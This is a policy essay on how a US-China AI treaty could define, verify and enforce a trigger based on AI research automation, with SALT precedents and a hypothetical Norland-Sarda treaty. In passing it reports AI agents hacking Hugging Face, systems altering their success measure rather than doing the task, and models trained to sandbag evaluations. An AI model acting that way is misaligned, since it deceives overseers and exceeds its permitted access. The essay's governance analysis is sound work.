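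CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more pessimistic than Goldstein and Salib. It considers China far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to agree, in 2024, that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

Goldstein and Salib's argument depends heavily on the freeze being permanent. It is weak against a 180-day freeze, which is much easier to accept than one with no end date. Opinion in China also varies. In a dialogue in the People's Daily, 人民日报 (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow down slightly than to rush, and called for an international body with the power to enforce its decisions.

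### What the Chinese terms cover

A treaty between the United States and China would need Chinese and English texts. Several of the obvious terms for a trigger don't match between the two languages, and some are disputed within China as well.

Company leaders now openly discuss recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进 in the standard Chinese translation). Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls it a critical path to human-level AI and warns that it creates new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Tencent's chief AI scientist calls it "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

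Other laboratories do similar work under other names. Qian cites the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, which feeds records of its AI agents' work straight back into training and reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环). Neither it nor MiniMax mentioned recursive self-improvement, so an inspector who searched Chinese documents for the standard term would miss both.

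Many Chinese scientists expect the decisive feedback loop in AI progress to depend on robots that learn from the physical world, which would be slower than software improving software. Qian links this expectation partly to China's shortage of chips and its strength in manufacturing. A milestone that counted only software research would therefore measure progress on the route where the United States is ahead.

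Chinese official usage is ambiguous about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) stated that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend". The English phrase omits the Chinese text's reference to recursive self-enhancement (自我递归提升). An explainer published the same month by the news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) draws the line much later. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) accepts that AI systems improve themselves within limits people set, but finds no public evidence of "ignition" (点火), the point at which an improved system is also better at making the next improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent on OpenAI's "RSI Index", but the explainer notes that the index measures the ability to take part in AI research and does not test for ignition.

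"Intelligence explosion" has a similar problem. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qiushi, November 2026), 青原 warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during a 智能爆发, and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take this phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst". Huxiu's commentary *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (虎嗅网, 2026) uses a different word for I. J. Good's 1965 idea, 智能爆炸, in which the last two characters mean a detonation. An American could read the Qiushi essay as accepting Good's theory when the writer may have meant only a period of rapid progress.

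The most troublesome term is 失控, "loss of control". China's first AI safety framework, in 2024, covered the extreme case, in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for power. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence. But according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), regulators' May 2026 guidelines for AI agents also listed "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software flaws. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026) used 失控 both for that incident and for the possibility that AI might escape all human control. A treaty triggered by 失控 would have taken effect in July 2026 if the term includes such incidents, but might never take effect if it means only the escape of AI from all human control.

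The differences reflect real disagreements as well as problems of language. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Ma Xingjun, who researches "safe" recursive self-improvement at Fudan University, told 张 (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, that AI is still essentially a tool and that talk of doom is exaggerated. He has also seen AI systems change the measure of success instead of completing the task. Two negotiators could sign a text about "preventing loss of control" while one has extinction in mind and the other unreliable software. A treaty would be safer if it avoided such terms, counted specific events, and included the same worked cases in both languages.

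### The "heavy" missile in SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which froze their numbers of launchers for intercontinental missiles for five years. The Soviet Union had about 300 launchers for very large missiles, and American negotiators feared that it would put more such missiles into its other silos. Article II, as reprinted by the National Academies, prohibited converting launchers for "light" or older missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones, but the agreement did not define "heavy", its most contested word.

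The Soviet delegation refused to agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, so the Americans put a unilateral statement on record, which appears with the agreement in *1972 SALT I* (1972). They regretted the refusal and said the United States would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then operational on either side. They also said they expected the Soviet Union to take this into account.

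The two sides did agree on a numerical limit for silos, whose dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. Even that left room for argument, because a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more volume.

In 1973 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-19, which replaced many of its light SS-11 missiles. The SS-19 was about 50 percent larger by volume and could carry several times the payload, so it counted as heavy under the American statement. But Moscow had never accepted that statement, and the US government acknowledged that the new missile did not violate the agreement. A joint commission handled compliance questions, but it could settle them only if both governments were willing.

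The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that terms such as "heavy" stayed undefined because this suited Soviet strategy, not through accident or misunderstanding. That is probably right about "heavy", but both sides argued for definitions that suited them. According to Russian Life (2007), an early obstacle was that Soviet negotiators wanted to define "strategic" weapons as any that could reach the other side's territory, which would have counted American aircraft based in Europe but not Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe.

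The parties took seven years to agree on a definition of a heavy missile. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), signed in 1979, counts a missile as heavy if it exceeds the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed by the date of signature. That missile was the SS-19, so the treaty classed as light the weapon that the American statement was supposed to prevent.

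An AI treaty could go wrong in the same way. If Norland declared at the signing that it considered research automated once AI systems led half of all projects, and Sarda said nothing, Sarda could pass that level without breaking any promise. Norland might not even know this had happened, whereas American satellites and radar could at least measure the SS-19.

Chinese officials may not welcome the comparison with SALT. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts that when an American visitor to Beijing mentioned how long US-Soviet nuclear coordination had taken, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (苏 and 贾, 2025), by two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, objects that nuclear analogies overlook how differently AI works, and that Cold War analogies reduce the world to two powers. Both objections are fair,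 but the lesson about undefined terms does not depend on nuclear physics or the number of parties.

### Ways to settle the definition

**An agreement could activate when any one of several triggers is met**, so each state could add the measure it trusts. The United States might add the share of research that AI leads, and China might add a limit on robots that improve themselves. But each added trigger raises the chance of a false alarm. If four measures each had an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 34 percent. This design also doesn't change how gains are distributed, because the first trigger met still freezes the gap between the states.

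A treaty could revise its trigger on a schedule. 青原 describes the target of AI governance as constantly moving, and calls for flexible rules that adjust over time without one regulatory model for every country. A schedule fits that view, but if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, so an annual revision would always be late. Each revision would also reopen the original dispute, and by then states would know more about who stood to lose. A state that preferred the old level could refuse to change it. The treaty could reduce this problem by fixing a formula for revisions in advance, or by automatically replacing the old trigger with a stricter one if the parties failed to agree.

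**Compensation for the follower.** The leader could offer the follower something in return for freezing the gap, such as more time. If Sarda could continue for three months after Norland stopped, the gap would shrink from six months to three, halfway between the first two rules. The leader could also offer access to computing, which China would value, since 青原 objects to export controls. Renting out computing is safer for the leader than selling chips, because the leader can cut off a renter but can't recall chips it has shipped. In late 2026, however, Washington was restricting access. According to Rhodium Group, a new rule closed the loophole through which Chinese developers rented American computing in overseas data centers.

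SALT I allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine missiles and the United States 710, partly to compensate for the Americans having more long-range bombers and bases closer to their rival. The Senate approved the deal but demanded roughly equal limits in future agreements. An American president who let China catch up for three months could expect at least as much resistance.

**The parties could agree on a deliberately vague description and let a panel apply it.** The description might be AI systems doing most of the work of AI research. Unlike SALT I, this agreement would give somebody the power to rule on what the description covers. It would also handle unexpected technology better, including the robots that Chinese scientists have in mind. But the parties would then dispute who sits on the panel. On Norland and Sarda's panel, the five-vote rule lets the leader's members block any finding.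 A four-vote rule would favor whichever state the chair leaned toward, so a state that rejected a definition might also reject a chair.

Only compensation changes who gains, so the other three are unlikely to be enough while the gap is wide. The Huxiu commentary on Good's idea suggests a more gradual approach, with five levels of self-improvement. Ordinary research assistance needs no special limits, systems that do most of the research need a license and continuous audits, and fully recursive systems may run only under supervision and with joint international evaluation. If duties increased in steps like these, a state would have less to lose in an argument over any one definition than if a single threshold separated free development from a pause.

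## How would one state know that another had reached the milestone?

Even if two states agree on how to define the milestone, each must still find out what is happening inside the other's companies, and AI research automation produces few signs visible from outside. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from its seismic waves, but a company that hands its experiments over to AI systems may keep the same offices, data centers and products for months.

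Arms inspectors could usually rely on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable test for revealing a dangerous system before it does harm. There is also no instrument that can measure whether a person or an AI thought of an experiment.

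Products on the market are a poor guide too. In August 2026, independent benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup in AI capabilities, while Anthropic's own data suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank). A foreign government that tested only public models would probably have found no speedup either.

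The developer and its government know best whether the milestone has been reached, but if they are ahead, they may have the most to lose by reporting it. Sarda would therefore want to check Norland's reports against evidence from evaluators inside the companies, from observation of data centers and chips, and from spies and whistleblowers.

### The state's own report

A company can report accurately and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speedup from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a treaty's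 trigger were a factor of two, readers of the public version would think the milestone had clearly not been reached, while readers of the private version would see that it was close and might already have been passed.

Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

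Those faults appeared in a report by a company that had invited outside criticism. A government reporting to a rival would have more reason to choose the favorable reading. One remedy is to hold individuals responsible for the figures. American law does this for financial reports by requiring chief executives to certify them and punishing false statements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions. Scher considers such statements inexpensive but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would at least give inspectors a specific claim to test.

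### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September plan would place evaluators inside each frontier company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing.

Evaluators had been working with much less. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR could also run a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could then edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

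Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a model just before release could not have caught the OpenAI hacking incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing would be just as unsuitable for detecting a treaty milestone, because a company can automate its research with a model it never releases.

In October Anthropic began to carry out its commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. The company was also in early talks with Hugging Face, one of the firms that OpenAI's agents had hacked. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports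 that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Access of this kind can let investigators answer questions that outsiders could not. For its study of Anthropic's acceleration, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing data, computing use and the performance of unreleased models. Lorica notes that METR became confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

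However, a foreign reader has to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Even people who saw the removed material could often interpret it in more than one way.

Wagman objects that evaluators can establish what happens inside a laboratory but can't settle the question between rival states. The United States, she argues, would still not know whether China was complying, and China could not be sure that American laboratories had stopped. She is right about the present arrangement, in which an American company chooses the evaluators and can withhold their evidence.

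A treaty could instead have an international body appoint the inspectors. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests placing auditors from an international authority in AI companies. But an inspector from Sarda with an employee's access would see the methods that Norland's developer most wants to keep from competitors.

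IFP describes a possible way around this. An AI system that both sides trust would read the sensitive records, report only whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. The technology is immature, and two states that cannot agree on a human chair may also struggle to agree on an AI system.

### Data centers and chips

Computing equipment is much easier to observe than research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, examines how states could oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors could install devices that record a data center's power use or the data passing between its chips, and compare the readings with the operator's declarations.

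*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that outsiders can detect, from a distance, a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This is a single study, and it did not establish how small a facility outsiders could find. MIRI's draft agreement would require monitoring of anything above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times lower. Research can need even less computing power. Scher cites a finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s.

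This gap would be a serious problem for a ban on research, but it matters less for detecting the milestone. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a frontier developer also needs big data centers, and rival governments can generally name the companies that have them. Sarda would have more difficulty learning what the chips were doing. AI agents that choose experiments may use the same chips and about as much power as agents that write software for customers. Sarda could observe a data center to decide where to send inspectors, but not to determine whether AI systems led half of the projects there.

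AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that it would be extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run if inspectors could question employees and examine equipment by hand. That is plausible for a large run, which occupies many chips for weeks. But automation can increase without a new run, so the interviews would probably be more useful than the equipment checks.

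### Intelligence and whistleblowers

An informant can reveal things that a satellite cannot, such as a laboratory's private estimate that it has passed the trigger. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own surveillance and prohibited the other from interfering with it. IFP expects intelligence agencies to play a large part in any AI agreement that states reach before better verification technology is ready. But the agencies' evidence can be hard to use in a formal dispute. Sarda might have a stolen document that proved its case but be unable to show it to the panel without exposing the person who took it.

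Whistleblower programs produce evidence that is easier to discuss openly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI agreement might also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues consider such programs ready to use but cannot predict how well the programs would work, because that depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal those people are.

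Automation will tend to reduce the number of people who know about a laboratory's progress. A laboratory with 2,000 researchers has 2,000 potential informants, but if AI systems replace most of them, fewer people will be able to report that progress just as the milestone approaches. Inspectors could partly make up for this by monitoring the AI systems, which, as Scher notes, raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

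### When the methods could be ready

States could begin interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools did not yet exist, but physical inspections of data centers could often take their place. Baker and colleagues think it will be possible to circumvent devices attached to chips and security features built into the chips until researchers make substantial progress.

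Monitoring built into chips will take the longest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment another four years. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028.

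IFP reports that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. It wants the US government and industry to form a consortium that would test prototypes and build one fully verifiable data center. Until such tools exist, governments that want a reliable agreement may have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centers down. IFP therefore warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, since a complete stop is easier to check than a limit on particular kinds of research.

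### False alarms and missed crossings

Inspectors can wrongly find that a developer has passed the trigger (a false alarm) or fail to notice that one has (a missed crossing).

Suppose inspectors carry out 1,000 quarterly reviews, each with a 90 percent chance of reaching the right answer, and in 100 of them the developer has passed the trigger. The inspectors catch 90 of those crossings and miss 10. They also get 10 percent of the other 900 reviews wrong, which produces 90 false alarms, so half of all their alarms are false.

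If a second, equally accurate team checks every alarm, it confirms 81 of the real crossings and only 9 of the false alarms, so 90 percent of the confirmed alarms are right. But missed crossings rise from 10 to 19. The improvement also depends on the two teams making mistakes independently. If both rely on the same flawed staff survey, the second will tend to repeat the first's errors.

The harm from a false alarm or a missed crossing depends on which duties the milestone activates. Under the invented treaty, a false alarm could stop developers in both states from starting larger training runs for 180 days. A crossing that inspectors detect three months late gives Norland that much time for unrestricted research. If automation has doubled Norland's pace, it makes six months of progress at the old rate in that time while Sarda makes three, and its lead grows from nine months to twelve.

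Whether Sarda could tolerate that depends on how fast it could respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that a pause between two leading AI powers can last only as long as each side could still respond in time if the other secretly moved ahead. By that standard, quarterly reviews would be too slow if three months of undetected research could produce a decisive lead.

The parties could set a different standard of proof for each duty. One alarm might be enough to send in a joint inspection team, while limits on training would require confirmation by a second team with its own evidence.

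### Handling a dispute before the determination

In the invented example, Norland's developer objected to the counting manual only after Sarda had invoked the agreement. The panel then had 30 days to settle an argument about tuning runs, which the two states could have started months earlier. The treaty could let either state send the other written questions once a developer came within ten percentage points of the trigger. Norland's largest developer reported 44 percent in the first quarter of 2029, so Sarda could have asked then.

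Norland would have two weeks to answer with records. If Sarda was not satisfied, a joint team would visit the developer and list which facts both sides accepted and which they still disputed. The panel would then have to rule only on the disputed facts. The United States and China could send such questions through their new channel for AI incidents.

Negotiators could model the visit on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. The executive council can block an abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. As with the oil-sharing system, the process goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

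No state has ever used this right to request an inspection. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, which would embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing. Regular visits to every large developer would avoid this problem, because inspections would not depend on one government accusing another.

Norland might still refuse to open some of its records. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusal itself as a violation. But Norland might only be protecting trade secrets or classified work, so it would be fairer to offer a narrower check first. An expert from a third country would read the disputed records on site and report only whether people or AI systems led each project. If Norland refused that too, the panel could count the disputed projects as led by AI.

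## What would the parties have to do once the trigger was reached?

In the invented treaty, the determination meant that Norland had a week to notify Sarda, a joint team had 90 days to test the newest system, and both states had to limit training runs. By notifying Sarda, Norland would give up little more than some privacy, but a slowdown could reduce its lead. Researchers have written much more about slowing development than about the milder duties of notification and testing, but even on slowing development, Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means".

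### Mutual notification

A notice should let the rival judge how urgent the situation is without teaching it to build the same system. Norland could report:

- which developer reached the trigger, and with what figure;
- how that developer's most capable system, released or not, scores on agreed tests;
- whether the system is already helping to build its successor;
- how the developer divides its computing power among customers, safety work and research;
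- any serious incident, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test environment.

Norland's government can pass this information on within days only if its law already requires developers to supply it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that companies start sharing some of it with outside reviewers now, including how they allocate computing power and whether they trained their models to appear safer than they are.

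The notice should go from government to government, since the governments are the parties. The United States and China could use their new channel for AI incidents if each side staffs it with people who can interpret a technical report.

The deadline could be modeled on a 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, with the date, launch area and expected impact area. Nobody can schedule a milestone like a launch, so an AI notice would have to come afterward. The parties could require a one-page notice within 24 hours of the developer's own figures passing the trigger, and a full report within a week of the determination. If the panel later decided the figures were wrong, the early notice would have done little harm.

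Sarda would also have to report, and it might be more reluctant than Norland, because admitting that its developers had reached only 30 percent would show Norland how far ahead it was.

### Joint evaluation

The joint team should test the most capable system that each large developer in either state is using, even if it is unreleased. If the team tested only Norland's systems, Sarda would learn a great deal about them without revealing anything about its own.

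Each state could choose half of the testers, but the parties need to approve the names, the level of access and the secure rooms before the trigger is reached. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to find it harder to agree on auditors than the US government would find it to choose them alone. If the parties left the choice until after the determination, they could spend much of the 90 days on it.

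Secrecy limits what the testers can find out. In the simplest arrangement, they work at the developer's site, give the system tasks and take away only the scores, while the model weights and training code stay there. But a developer could train its system to do badly on the tests. To detect this, the AI Futures Project suggests giving the system extra training on the test tasks, which may bring out an ability that ordinary tests miss. It also suggests having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that the system was trained to do badly. Both methods require far deeper access than running the tests does, and Norland would be giving that access to a rival.

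The parties also have to settle what counts as passing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a trial in which well-motivated testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. They spent 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded in all ten. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A joint team of twelve would work about 6,000 hours in 90 days, only twice as long as those testers, so its failure to elicit harmful output would be only modest evidence of safety.

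Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If so, tests can provide grounds for keeping limits but hardly for lifting them, and the treaty has to specify what happens if the results are inconclusive.

Alternatively, the parties could have several independent assessors estimate the risk, and compare the weighted average of their estimates with a maximum. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, a maximum existential risk of 1 percent a month from each company. That is about 11 percent a year, more than 5,000 times the 0.002 percent that Barten took from nuclear safety. The group chose such a high figure because it was considering what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. Two states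 that had both agreed to slow down could set a much lower maximum.

### Delaying a training run

A slowdown could restrict training runs, model releases, the use of AI systems as researchers, or the computing power used for research. The hypothetical treaty restricts training runs, which are relatively easy to observe, but a recent case suggests that restricting them might gain very little time.

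Anthropic recently delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) until January and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The delay is at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

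The estimate assumes that researchers and AI agents keep running experiments and improving algorithms, so the January run would presumably start with better methods and recover most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. The model may also leave out a change in staffing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement, and a commenter there points out that Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

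Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay could hurt a company's position without having much effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The six-week delay also helped Anthropic shift staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

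If the same proportion held for the invented treaty's 180 days, its limit on training would gain only 9 to 13 days. The proportion would probably be higher over a longer period, because developers would eventually need large runs to benefit from what they learned in small ones. But the treaty also lets them repeat runs of the old size, which would lower the gain.

A ban on release would do even less to slow automated research, since developers could still use their unreleased models. It could also widen Norland's lead over Sarda. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to American algorithms and to distillation (training a model on a better model's output). If Norland stopped releasing models, Sarda's developers would have less to learn from, while Norland's could continue their research.

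### Amodei's speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. In the passage on that limit, which Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make their chips calculate more efficiently. At the other end is recursive self-improvement without any human intervention or understanding, which Amodei calls "full RSI" and thinks no company should attempt.

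He would set the limit by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its version covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so a new model can work on safety immediately.

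Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude absurdly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would follow once self-improvement took off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days.

Research would continue during the wait, however. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both versions in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new AI model triggers another wait, but it is still modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei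 had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

The rule also depends on what "significantly" means. A developer could split one large improvement into several small ones, none of them significant by itself.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months. This would keep the newest models from helping to design their successors, so a model with harmful aims would have less chance to pass those aims on. The wait would matter most if automated research turned out to be very fast, so a government that doubts this could accept the rule, believing it would lose little.

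A waiting period preserves the leader's advantage. If both states had to use models at least nine months old, Norland's researchers would still have better AI help than Sarda's. A fixed ceiling on the capability of AI systems used for research would restrict only Norland until Sarda caught up. Choosing between these rules would therefore revive the dispute over whether a trigger should preserve the leader's advantage or eliminate it.

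### Capping the computing power for research

Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting companies to using 15 percent of their computing to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. A stricter, earlier version by the AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

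Safety research and capability research overlap, so a company could use the safety share to improve its models. To discourage this, the group would have companies publish nearly all the code and results from that share, which would let competitors benefit from work the company had paid for. Companies could also exploit the customer share, for example by having an outside firm generate training data and sell it back to them. The group would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

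| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capability research | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

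These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent evidence, and they refer to different milestones. But the difference between three days and a year is large enough to suggest that a treaty should limit the resources that go into research, because a limit on when training may start leaves those resources free for other work.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately. A waiting period has more effect later, when AI systems do more of the research, so it suits an agreement that takes effect at an advanced stage of automation.

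Neither limit could start on time without reliable records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period requires verified accounts of a company's computing, because the company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. In Larsen and Dean's scheme, each company would keep a database of its workloads, listing the chip-hours, user and AI model for each one. Norland and Sarda should require companies to keep these records at all times, and should test the system for at least a few quarters before the trigger is reached.

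### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, includes such limits in a complete international deal. The scenario recommends what governments should do and does not predict that they will. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country must first publicly declare its computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses new training runs, probably with equipment that lets data centers run existing models but not train new ones. After a long negotiation, training resumes under permanent rules.

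This gives negotiators time to write those rules, as MacAskill's one-month pause does, but it lasts until they finish. It also avoids the weakness of the seabed mining deadline, because the limits stay in place if the talks stall, so the leader gains nothing by delaying.

The permanent rules depend on what the group calls total research transparency. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that everyone could see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, such as training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Other states could then object to dangerous work and negotiate a ban on it. But publication would also give better algorithms to people outside the agreement, and no state could take them back.

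The two states would also raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s with systems at about the level of top human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

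Plan A has no measured trigger, but a conditional agreement could follow the same order of duties if the monitoring equipment were ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates that preparing the monitoring technology would take one to two years. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The AI Futures Project warns that without this preparation, each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips. Norland and Sarda would find that much harder to accept than a limit on new training, so they should install the equipment before the trigger is reached.

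### How the limits would end

Notification and joint testing could continue indefinitely, but few governments would accept a slowdown without knowing how it might end. Finke examines how one might end under an agreement in which China and NATO members cap the computing power used in training.

Finke considers the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, perhaps the closest precedent. It had a 15-year term that the parties could extend by five years. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The treaty did not specify what conditions would make its limits unnecessary, and Finke found no such criteria in the other agreements surveyed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Negotiators of an AI agreement can therefore copy START's time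 limit and withdrawal clause, but will have to devise their own test of safety.

Finke rates seven possible conditions for relaxing the limits. The criteria include accuracy, which is how well a condition reflects whether the danger has passed, and sovereignty, which is how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
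| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

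Progress in safety and preparedness is the only condition that scores high on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important quality, but experts disagree on how much progress would be enough. Counting incidents is easier, and one database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025. But a state that wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause incidents, and a period with few incidents under the limits would not show that AI would be safe without them.

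Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organization to propose the conditions. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. This should give the parties time to respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up.

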